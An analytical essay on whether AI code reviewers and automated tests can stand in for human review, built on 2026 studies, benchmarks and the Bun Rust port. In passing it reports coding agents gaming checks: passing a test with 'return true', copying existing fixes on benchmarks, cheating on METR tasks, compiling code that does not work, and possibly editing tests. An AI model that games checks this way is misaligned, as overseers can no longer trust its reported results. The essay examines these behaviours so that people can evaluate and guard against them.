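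Precision matters too, because developers who see many false alarms will start dismissing real defects. It is also much easier to measure than recall, since a company can ask its engineers which findings were wrong, but measuring recall requires learning about defects the reviewer missed. This is probably why companies publish so much more about precision.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) announced the commercial version of the company's reviewer, whose design is similar to Cloudflare's. A review takes about 20 minutes and generally costs $15 to $25, far more than a review at Cloudflare. All the accuracy figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product.

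Before Anthropic introduced the reviewer, 16% of its changes received substantive comments, and now 54% do. The increase could mean that the reviewer finds more bugs, or only that it comments more freely. It reports findings on 84% of changes with more than 1,000 lines, compared with 31% of those under 50 lines.

Engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, which suggests high precision, but this figure excludes any false alarms they ignore without marking. Clinton says Anthropic gained confidence in the findings by requiring agents to write a proof that each one is valid. This should reduce false alarms, but it may lower recall, because an agent can't report a real bug that it fails to prove.

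Clinton says Anthropic's automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which is the nearest thing to a recall figure. If so, the other two thirds would still have reached customers. These bugs had already escaped the checks in use at the time, so they were probably harder to find than most, and the reviewer may catch more than a third of bugs in general.

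The comparison may also overstate how well the agents find defects. Clinton says the review agents draw on records of past incidents. If those records covered the incidents in the comparison, the agents had hints, and he doesn't say whether Anthropic removed those incidents from the records.

Even a fair estimate of this kind wouldn't show whether an AI reviewer can replace human reviewers. Suppose human reviewers had stopped 70 of 100 bugs and the other 30 had caused incidents. If the AI reviewer catches ten of those 30, that shows what it adds to human review. A company that wants to drop human review also needs to know how many of the 70 the AI reviewer would catch.

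### What four large studies of open-source review show

Outside researchers can't usually see company code, so they study open-source projects. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code in 300 such projects, from 2022 to November 2025. The AI reviewers included GitHub Copilot, CodeRabbit, Cursor and Claude Code. GitHub's records don't show which version of a tool wrote a comment, so the results combine models of very different ability, all from before 2026.

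More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments pointed out a defect or suggested an improvement. Defects accounted for 99% of Cursor's comments and 20% of Claude Code's. People also suggested many improvements. AI reviewers rarely asked questions, but 31% of people's comments on human-written code were attempts to understand it, such as asking why a change removed something.

Developers adopted 16.6% of the AI reviewers' code suggestions and 56.5% of those from people. A suggestion that developers don't adopt can still point to a real bug. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had answered but not adopted. In 28.7% of cases the suggestion was wrong, in 24.0% the developer fixed the problem another way, and in 11.2% the developer claimed to have fixed it but the researchers found no matching edit. The adoption rate therefore understates how often the AI reviewers' comments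 were useful, and it doesn't measure how many bugs they missed.

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), by the same researchers, covers 1.02 million reviewed changes in 207 projects up to February 2026, as the projects moved from human review to language models and then to agents. It reports faster decisions in two of the three groups of projects. In the group that switched rapidly to agents, review time fell by 4.5 days per thousand lines of code, from a starting point of 10.4 days. Projects that had relied heavily on earlier language models did not get significantly faster.

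The paper reports that review quality did not improve, but its measure of quality has little to do with missed defects. It counts warning signs in the review process, such as very large changes and missing descriptions. At least one sign appeared in 69 to 76% of human-only reviews and in 78 to 94% of those involving AI. Most of the difference came from a rule that flags any reviewer who handles at least half of an author's changes, which flags an AI reviewer that runs on every change even if it finds every bug.

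More worryingly, when an agent opened the review or several agents took part, agents did the inspection in 75 to 95% of cases, and the person then replied with one short comment. One reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. This comment suggests that human approval sometimes adds little to the agent's summary, although a short comment can also follow a careful reading.

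*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik et al., 2026) compared merge rates for agent-written changes on GitHub. Projects merged 45.20% of the 281 changes that only AI reviewers commented on, and 68.37% of the 1,176 that only people commented on. The paper concludes that AI reviewers can't effectively replace people. But maintainers are probably more likely to comment on changes they want, so a lack of human comments may mean that nobody was interested. Merge rates are also a strange way to judge reviewers, because a reviewer that exposes bad code should lower the merge rate.

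Chowdhury and colleagues blame noisy comments for many of the failures. They took the 98 abandoned changes that only AI reviewers had commented on and used keywords, partly checked by hand, to find comments about serious issues. In 60.2% of these changes, at most 30% of the comments qualified. They did not do the same for merged changes, whose comments may have been just as noisy. They count 13 review tools among the abandoned changes but don't identify the models behind them.

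In the newest of these studies, *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) found 248,641 agent-written changes that had received at least one AI review by April 2026, about 9% of the agent-written changes they identified. For 208,145 of them, the product that wrote the change also reviewed it, which would matter if the writing and reviewing agents miss the same defects. The records identify the product but not the model, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb state that their results don't describe whether the reviews were correct.

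None of these four studies could measure recall, because nobody knows how many defects the changes contained.

### Tests with known bugs

Measuring recall requires code changes with confirmed defects. Some researchers, including Kumar, use human reviewers' comments as the answer key. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) improves on this by turning the comments into executable tests. Claude Code, Codex, Devin Review and PR-Agent found only about 40% of the issues in that benchmark. With either method, an AI reviewer gets no credit for finding a bug that the human reviewers missed.

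A better method starts with a bug that people later fixed and traces it back to the change that introduced it. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) did this for 174 changes from open-source Python projects. The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the known bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, even though AI judges rated 78.0% of its comments useful. The judges counted style suggestions as useful, so the 78.0% isn't strictly precision. A team that judged this reviewer only by its comments might be pleased with it even though it missed over 90% of the known bugs.

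Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people and not act as gates. But their evidence about the best current agents is limited because, apart from Gemini, they tested only simple systems, in which a model either reviewed the edited lines in a single call or criticised and revised its own review.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest test so far. Its benchmark has 1,000 code changes from 98 open-source projects in five programming languages. Half contain a bug that a human reviewer caught before the merge, and half contain one that people found and fixed only afterwards. The AI reviewer can explore the codebase as it stood at the time, without internet access, and isn't told that the change contains a bug. It lists its findings in order of severity, and a panel of three models checks whether any of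 the first five describes the known bug.

| Model | Found, of bugs that reviewers had caught | Found, of bugs that reviewers had missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% |

Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs overall, at an average cost of $2.97 per review. These results support Monperrus's position more than any other results in this field. If the benchmark had exactly 500 bugs that human reviewers had caught and 500 that they had missed, Opus 5 would find about 398 of the first group and 321 of the second, or 719 in total. A project that replaced its human reviewers with Opus 5 would then lose about 102 catches and gain about 321.

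However, the human score is exactly 50% because Yang and colleagues took half the bugs from each group, not because anyone reviewed these changes for the experiment. They say they saw similar numbers of both kinds while collecting the data, which gives the figure some basis, but the benchmark can't include bugs that nobody has found.

Yang and colleagues also calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This assumes that people would find the same bugs with the agent's comments in front of them, but the paper cites a controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews redirected expert developers' attention. The developers found a larger number of minor issues but not of serious ones.

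The benchmark also doesn't measure precision. Every change in it contains a known bug, so the results don't show how often an agent would raise a false alarm about sound code. Opus 5 listed about six findings per review, and Opus 4.6 about two. If only the top finding counts, Opus 5's lead on bugs that reviewers had caught shrinks to 2.9 percentage points (48.3% against 45.4%). Much of its gain on these bugs therefore comes from reporting more, and the benchmark doesn't show how many of the extra findings were wrong.

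The team, most of whom work at Microsoft, also built 800 tasks from two very large private codebases at one company, where performance was up to 25.5% lower than on public code. Only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the edited lines, compared with 46.1% of the public ones, but that difference explained only a fifth of the performance gap. The models may have lacked knowledge specific to the company. They may also have seen some of the open-source fixes during training, which would make the public results too high.

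### Which bugs the agents miss

Yang and colleagues also found that the odds of an agent finding a bug were 2.6 times higher if the bug was visible in the edited lines than if finding it required other files, knowledge of the project or running the program. For example, an agent that finds a hidden bug half the time should find a similar but visible one about 72% of the time. Agents also did better on severe bugs and worse on large changes and usability problems.

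They also did worse on changes that were bug fixes. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent concentrates on whether the fix works and pays less attention to what the fix breaks. The shop's discount-code change has this problem, because it fixes the pasted space but also merges two offers.

Part of the problem may be that the agents mostly read code rather than run it. Opus 5 executed code in only 9.7% of its steps. The researchers examined 20 tasks on which the agents differed and found cases where an agent relied on a misleading description or code comment, or misunderstood how an outside library behaves.

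Using several agents improved results by 4.7% at more than five times the cost, while instructions to explore more widely improved them by up to 5.8% for 10% more money. Cloudflare's approach may still be worthwhile, because it gives each agent a fixed speciality, which this experiment did not test directly. But a team should probably try better instructions before paying for seven reviewers.

Agents did better than people on severe bugs and reliability, but people were clearly better at catching maintainability problems. Consistent with this, *Human-AI Synergy* found that code tended to become slightly longer and more complex when developers adopted an AI reviewer's suggestion, while suggestions from people tended to reduce complexity slightly.

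A reviewer can also find real bugs that maintainers wouldn't fix. In *PROBE*, agents searched whole codebases, and human and AI judges considered 85% of the findings valid. But *PROBE* estimates that, at their current pace, maintainers would leave more than two thirds of those valid bugs unfixed for at least ten years. Some are probably too minor to fix, and others may remain only because nobody has noticed them. Either way, a gate that blocked every change with a valid finding would delay a lot of code over faults that projects currently leave in place.

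The evidence best supports leaving the search for local mistakes visible in the edited code to AI reviewers, such as a reversed condition, wrong arithmetic or a missing check for an empty value. In a small change, a person who also looks for these mistakes will often add little. But even the best agent in Yang and colleagues' test missed a fifth of the bugs that people had caught, so a second search is still worthwhile where a missed bug could do serious harm.

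Cloudflare says its system isn't a replacement for human review with today's models. It says the agents struggle to judge whether a change takes the architecture in the right direction. They can notice that a change alters an interface, but can't confirm that every system using it has adapted. They also miss some faults that occur only when operations happen in a particular order.

A company could reduce some of these weaknesses by letting the agents read the other systems' code, consult its design records and run the program under load. This access won't help when nobody has written down the requirement, such as whether "SPRING 10" and "SPRING10" are different offers.

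## Is a second agent an independent check?

Even the best AI reviewers miss some defects, and adding a second agent helps only if it catches defects that the first one missed. Monperrus proposes requiring several agents to agree before a change merges, and Anthropic already runs several in parallel.

### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a defect with probability *m*. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability *m*². If they tend to miss the same defects, the chance is higher. The correlation *r* measures this tendency: it is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when the two reviewers always miss the same defects. The chance that both miss is

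*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

For reviewers who each miss 30% of defects, the second term is *r* × 0.21, which gives these results:

| Correlation | Both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

At a correlation of 1, the second reviewer adds nothing.

Adding more reviewers may not help. Suppose a model never notices 20% of defects, perhaps because it doesn't know the relevant rule, and misses each of the others one time in eight by chance. Overall, it misses 30% of defects. Two runs of this model miss about 21%, and five runs miss about 20%, because repetition removes only the chance misses. Five independent reviewers with the same 30% miss rate would miss about 0.2%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a panel of models may therefore provide far fewer independent judgements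 than it has members. Having agents vote on each finding doesn't help with defects that every agent misses, because no agent has reported them.

### Separately written programs that fail together

Software engineers met this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. This is very reliable if the versions fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption. Twenty-seven programmers from two universities each wrote a missile-defence program from the same specification without communicating, and the researchers ran every version on a million random inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later analysis traced most of the shared failures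 to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Of these, 27 never failed on the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three programming languages.

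Majority voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a group of three failed on 131. However, one very bad program caused more than half of the individual failures, and two reliable programs could easily outvote it. When two of the three programs shared a mistake, the majority was wrong. Almost a third of the groups failed, on an average of about 416 inputs each.

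*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

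These experiments measured how agents write code, and the results may not hold for reviewing it. But contest problems have precise specifications, while a complaint that "pasted discount codes don't work" leaves much more room for two agents to make the same wrong assumption.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. The rate was higher for models from the same company, and for more accurate models even when they came from different companies. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the *r* in the formula. It matters more for voting, where a shared wrong answer can look like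 confirmation.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are after allowing for their accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if they are independent, so raw agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. Their measure, called CAPA, corrects for this:

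CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree 90% of the time and would agree 80% of the time by chance, CAPA is (0.9 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 0.5. Observed agreement accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as fairly similar.

Earlier research had found that models favour their own output when they act as judges. Goel and colleagues found that this bias extends to models similar to the judge. Nine models judged answers from 39 others without an answer key, and they gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, as measured by CAPA, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B as correct 67% of the time, although on the multiple-choice versions of the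 questions Llama got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

This suggests that an AI reviewer is more likely to accept a mistake it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Neither they nor Kim and colleagues tested code review, and the models they studied are now old, so the exact figures may not apply. But the trend is a problem for teams that combine the best models from several companies to get independent reviews.

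Many teams use the same product to write and review code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that Copilot reviewed 95.7% of the Copilot-written changes on GitHub that had an AI review, though a product may use different models for writing and reviewing.

### Claude reviewing Claude

Clinton claims that Anthropic's narrowly focused review agents "do not share biases and blindspots", but gives no data. Narrow instructions could help if a general reviewer checks performance but never gets to security. They are less likely to help if the underlying model lacks knowledge of a security rule, because telling it to concentrate on security doesn't supply that knowledge.

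paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, criticises the Claude Code team for exactly this. He is a developer who publishes under that name, and he points out that every AI reviewer in the team's account is Claude. In his own work, Codex, Grok or Gemini reviews a change after Claude has done so, and Claude then checks the new findings against the code.

His logs from 20 September to 27 October 2026 contain 51 such reviews. In 45 of them, the other model found at least one bug that Claude accepted as real, and in 29 it found a serious one. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment timeout, and another let one user read another's files. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong.

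paddo is open about how rough these figures are. He ran the Claude reviews at medium effort. Some code arrived between the two reviews, so Claude never had a chance to catch a few of the bugs. One large change accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews with serious findings. A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and he checked only some of them by hand. The 51 reviews also cover far fewer than 51 changes, since the serious bugs came from only about ten.

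The main problem is that paddo didn't compare the other models with a second Claude review, which might also have found many of these bugs. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026), two runs of a review pipeline with identical first-round instructions found the planted defect in 15 and 20 of 24 attempts. A second round added three and two more, which is less than the first-round difference of five between the runs. Kwon had only eight test cases, but the result shows how easily chance could produce some of paddo's findings.

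paddo has better evidence for blind spots from his tests of how models write code. On one task, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another, no company's model succeeded. These are a few examples that he chose, but they do include the repeated runs that his review figures lack.

### Four ways to make a second check more independent

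A second agent can differ from the first in its context, its instructions, its model or the evidence it uses. The Claude Code team changes the context by having an agent review edits without seeing the conversation that produced them. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, using 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, each with five planted errors.

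A fresh context made little difference. Claude's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original one, a gap that could easily be chance. The two reviews also found mostly the same errors. A repeat review in the original session scored only 21.7%, significantly worse than the review in a new session. The reviewer in the new session also didn't see the original request, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of a fresh context.

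There is less evidence about changing the instructions. Nogueira and colleagues found that the choice of prompt affected the benefit of voting much less than the choice of model. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate programming tasks into formal specifications, either twice in one language or once in each of two deliberately different languages. Using two languages reduced the rate at which wrong specifications agreed from 25.2% to 21.9% on one set of tasks and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another. Neither study tested reviewers with different specialities, so Clinton's claim has been neither proven nor refuted.

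Using a different model for the second review seems to help more. In Song's experiment, a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). In the mixed pair, Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors. They both missed 65, which implies a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses.

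But GPT-5.4 found 64 errors by itself, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. The mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 was a stronger reviewer, not because it was different from Claude. When Song compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, its lead fell to about four percentage points, which could be chance. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song also used an automatic matcher to decide which errors each reviewer had found, and didn't check its accuracy by hand.

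A different model also makes its own mistakes. Song attributed 187 of the other models' 1,995 false alarms to gaps in their knowledge, and 136 of those were claims that a feature or tool didn't exist. This supports paddo's practice of having Claude check the findings. But Claude may also reject a correct finding that falls in its own blind spot.

In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) gave four AI reviewers short programs that broke rules from specialised fields, and ran each reviewer five times. One program swapped the fuel reserves that jet and piston aircraft must carry. Gemini caught the error every time, but Claude missed it every time and wrote that the swapped values were correct, so it might well have rejected Gemini's finding if asked to check it. Another program broke a medical-coding rule, and all four reviewers missed the error in every run.

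Tests based on the written rules caught every bug, but each test targeted the exact bug in its program, an advantage ordinary tests wouldn't have. Zietsman argues that a different model may have different blind spots but still doesn't know what the code is supposed to do unless someone tells it.

*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) compares the effects of changing the model and changing the evidence. In its benchmark, two model calls must both approve a proposed action, and the data they rely on may be out of date or otherwise faulty. The table shows how often they approved an unsafe action:

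| | Both calls use the same source | Calls use independent sources |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

An independent source helped much more than a different model. The benchmark makes this result more likely because its faults are in the data, and it doesn't test code review. Independent sources also helped less when all of them were faulty, and different models still approved 41.4% of unsafe actions in that case. Still, the result fits Zietsman's argument and suggests that a team should give a second agent new information before seeking another opinion on the same edits.

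Anthropic already does some of this. Clinton says the company combines its agents with conventional security scanners, which check code for known problems without using a model.

In the online shop example, a model from another company could read the same complaint and edit, and also conclude that removing every space is harmless. An agent that checked the shop's list of current offers could find that "SPRING 10" and "SPRING10" would become the same code, even if it ran on the same model as the agent that wrote the change. But it would also miss the problem if the marketing manager had not yet added one of the offers to the list.

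## Can automated tests serve as the gate?

An AI reviewer's opinion can vary from one run to the next, while a well-made test gives the same result every time, and a misleading description of the change can't affect that result. But a test checks only the cases someone thought to include, so a pass shows only that the program works in those cases.

Suppose the online shop accepts vouchers on orders of $50 or more, and an agent writes this function:

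```python
def amount_to_pay(total, voucher):
    if total > 50:
        return total - voucher
    return total
```

It also writes two tests. An $80 order with a $10 voucher should cost $70, and a $20 order with the same voucher should still cost $20. Both tests pass, but the function has two faults. A customer who spends exactly $50 gets no discount, because the code requires an order of more than $50. A $100 voucher on an $80 order gives a price of minus $20.

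Many teams measure *coverage*, the share of lines of code that the tests run. Here it is 100%, because the two tests together run every line. Coverage reveals code that no test runs, but it can't show whether the tests use the right values.

A team can draw a firmer conclusion if it picks its test cases at random from real orders. If the function fails on a fraction *p* of orders, the chance that *n* random cases all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 1,000 cases and a failure rate of 0.3%, that chance is about 5%. So if all 1,000 cases pass, the team can be fairly confident that the function fails on fewer than 0.3% of orders, which could still mean almost 3,000 wrong bills in a million orders. Developers and agents usually choose their test cases by hand, so this guarantee doesn't apply.

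### Weak tests, strict tests and gamed tests

The voucher tests are too weak because they let wrong code through. Tests can also be too strict and reject correct code. For example, a test might require the exact words "Voucher not valid" and reject the agent's code because it shows the customer "This voucher isn't valid". An agent may also make a test pass without doing the task, as StrongDM's agent did with `return true`.

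Weak tests are the most dangerous of these in ordinary work because nothing draws attention to the cases they miss. Overly strict tests mostly waste time, but they can also encourage gaming, because an agent whose correct code fails a test can pass only by making the code worse or finding a way around the test.

### What OpenAI found in two sets of tests

The best public evidence on test quality comes from benchmarks, where researchers can examine why each attempt passed or failed. Monperrus relies on one of these, SWE-bench. OpenAI helped produce SWE-bench Verified, its hand-checked version with 500 tasks.

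In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised developers to stop relying on the benchmark, partly because models had increasingly seen its tasks in training. OpenAI had also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. According to Useful Machines, it found material flaws in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of them. That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full set. The rate among the other 362 tasks is probably lower, because OpenAI chose tasks that a capable model had trouble solving.

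OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then found that it had similar problems. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 tasks (27.4%) judged broken. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

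Some tests enforced implementation details that the task description never mentioned. Some descriptions left out requirements that the tests checked, and others pointed the agent towards the wrong behaviour. OpenAI explains that developers on the open-source projects had often written the tests to confirm one particular solution, so a different correct solution could fail. A company's own tests can have the same flaw, especially if the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests.

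The audit also found tests that were too weak to detect an incomplete solution. Engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, but the process led by AI agents did so in only 4.1%. The engineers may have been wrong, but the gap is a reason for caution about letting agents judge whether tests are good enough. Both figures may also be too low, because weak tests don't produce the puzzling failures that help an auditor find strict ones.

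The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound tasks could score at most 70%, so the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Perhaps weak tests accepted incomplete work, or the model's code happened to meet an unstated requirement or reproduced the original solution from memory. Strict tests also failed some correct work, so the score could be higher or lower than the share of tasks the agents got right.

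Even a sound test doesn't cover everything a maintainer cares about. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, asked open-source maintainers to judge agent-written changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of these changes, whereas a gate made only of tests would have merged them all. Some of the rejected changes had faults that the tests missed, while others worked but were badly written. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, and the models dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer agents may do better.

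### How often agents game the tests

In June, Cursor, which makes a coding agent and its own models, published a study of how Claude Opus 4.8 had passed tasks in the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had found an existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor made those fixes unavailable, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model fell by a similar amount. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already stopped using the benchmark because some models copied solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

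The 63% makes the model look less capable than it was, because it could have worked out many of the answers it copied. Out of 100 tasks, it passed about 87, and about 55 of those passes used an existing fix. If the other 32 passes didn't depend on access to fixes, the model must have solved about 41 of the 55 by itself once the fixes were gone.

Copying an existing fix also does more harm to a benchmark than to a company's code, because a fix from the project's own maintainers probably works. StrongDM's `return true` also passed a test, but it would have left the product broken. A team deciding how much to trust a test gate needs to know what share of passing changes don't do the task, which Cursor's figure doesn't show.

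METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that an automatic score can be badly wrong if nobody checks how the agent earned it. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. The gap doesn't mean that the model cheated on most tasks, because a few extra successes on the longest tasks can raise the estimate enormously.

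### What stronger gates can guarantee

Teams can make tests harder to game and less likely to miss a fault. The two faults in the voucher function show how the main methods differ.

Held-out tests, such as StrongDM's scenarios, stop an agent from writing code to fit the tests it can see. In the shop, a colleague who has read the voucher offer but not the code might write a scenario in which a customer spends exactly $50. But hiding a test doesn't make it thorough or fair. SWE-bench Pro hides its tests from the agents, yet they were too weak for some tasks and too strict for others. A held-out test should check only what the agent could reasonably infer from the request.

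In *property-based testing*, the developer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates many inputs to look for one that breaks it. For the voucher function, the rule might be that the amount to pay is never below zero or above the order total. The tool would soon try a voucher larger than the order and find the negative price. But it would miss the $50 fault, because charging the full price doesn't break the rule.

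A more precise rule would cover the $50 threshold, but random inputs might still miss it. If totals run up to $1,000 in whole cents, a randomly chosen total is exactly $50.00 about once in 100,000 tries. Good tools also try boundary values, which improves the odds. A pass means the tool found no counterexample among the inputs it tried. That is stronger evidence than two handwritten tests can provide, but it doesn't guarantee that the code is correct.

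*Mutation testing* checks the tests themselves. A tool inserts small faults into the program one at a time and runs the tests on each faulty version, called a *mutant*. If a test fails, it has caught the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant has survived, and the tests have a gap. The table shows four mutants of the voucher function:

| Inserted fault | Result of the two tests | Mutant |
|---|---|---|
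| Add the voucher instead of subtracting it | The $80 order fails | Caught |
| Charge nothing for orders below the threshold | The $20 order fails | Caught |
| Change "more than 50" to "50 or more" | Both pass | Survives |
| Change the threshold from 50 to 51 | Both pass | Survives |

The tests catch two of the four mutants, a *mutation score* of 50%, although their coverage is 100%. The third mutant happens to be the correct rule. The developer can see from its survival that no test checks an order of exactly $50, and she can look up the offer's terms.

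An agent told to raise the mutation score might instead run the existing function on a $50 order, see that it returns $50, and write a test that expects $50. That test would catch the mutant and raise the score, but it would also fail if someone corrected the fault in the function. Someone who knows the intended rule has to supply the expected answer.

Mutation testing also does little to reveal missing code. The function has no line that stops the price from falling below zero, so the tool has none to damage. Running the tests against every mutant also takes a lot of computing. A program with 1,000 mutants and a ten-minute test suite would need almost seven days on one machine, although tools can save time by running only the relevant tests.

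If an older program already does the job, the team can give both versions the same inputs and investigate any difference. The shop could replay last year's orders through its old checkout and the new one. This would expose the $50 fault if the old checkout was right and the orders included one for exactly $50. The comparison covers only the inputs the team tried, and it can't reveal a fault that the new program copies from the old one.

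This method would also help with the agent that stripped every space from discount codes. If customers had used both "SPRING 10" and "SPRING10", replaying old codes would show that one of them now gives a different discount. The developer would then have to find out whether the shop intended that change.

A *machine-checked proof* can cover every possible input. The developer writes a *formal specification*, a mathematical statement of what the program must do, and a proof checker verifies each step of an argument that the code satisfies it. If the specification requires the voucher function to return a price between zero and the order total, no valid proof exists until someone fixes the bug that produces a negative price. Once a proof exists, the price is guaranteed to stay in that range for every valid total and voucher.

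A proof shows only that the code matches its specification. If vouchers should apply to orders of $50 or more, but the developer specifies "more than $50", the checker will certify code that wrongly refuses them at exactly $50. Agents can help write specifications, but *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* found that two model-written versions can agree and still be wrong. A proof also assumes that everything outside the code it covers, such as the database that stores the vouchers, behaves as described. Proof is therefore most useful where a failure would be serious and people have already decided precisely what the code should do.

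### Bun's port from Zig to Rust

A test gate should work best when a team already has a program that behaves correctly and a large set of tests for it. Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, met these conditions when its creator, Jarred Sumner, decided to translate it into another programming language, Rust. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and uses it in Claude Code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude carried out the translation. Sumner works at Anthropic and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, so his account is the company's description of its own product.

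Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Zig programmers have to manage memory themselves, and Bun kept crashing or leaking memory when they made mistakes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. In effect, it proves a narrow property of the code, unless programmers bypass its checks with code marked *unsafe*.

Sumner and Claude spent about three hours discussing how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Sumner tried the process on three files before extending it to all 1,448. One instance of Claude translated each file, two others looked for faults, and another applied their corrections. At the busiest times, about 64 instances worked at once. The instances then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and began running the tests.

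Bun's developers had written the tests in TypeScript, so the same tests worked on both versions. On Debian Linux, the suite contained 60,624 tests, with about 1.39 million comparisons between actual and expected results. Tests failed in 972 files in the first CI run and in 23 files two days later. On 14 May, 11 days after the work began, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner checked that the tests had actually run, tried some commands himself, and merged more than a million lines.

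He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. The models would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. That figure excludes his own time and the cost of building the test suite over several years.

Besides relying on tests, Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days, read much of the new code beside the old, and checked that the AI reviewers caught differences between them. At one point Claude got code to compile without making all of it work, and Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions to prevent this. The port shows what one expert can supervise with the help of a very large test suite, but it doesn't show that the test suite would have been enough without him.

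Outside critics also said that the team had altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass, according to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*. Sumner says that the team skipped or deleted no tests, but that does not rule out edits.

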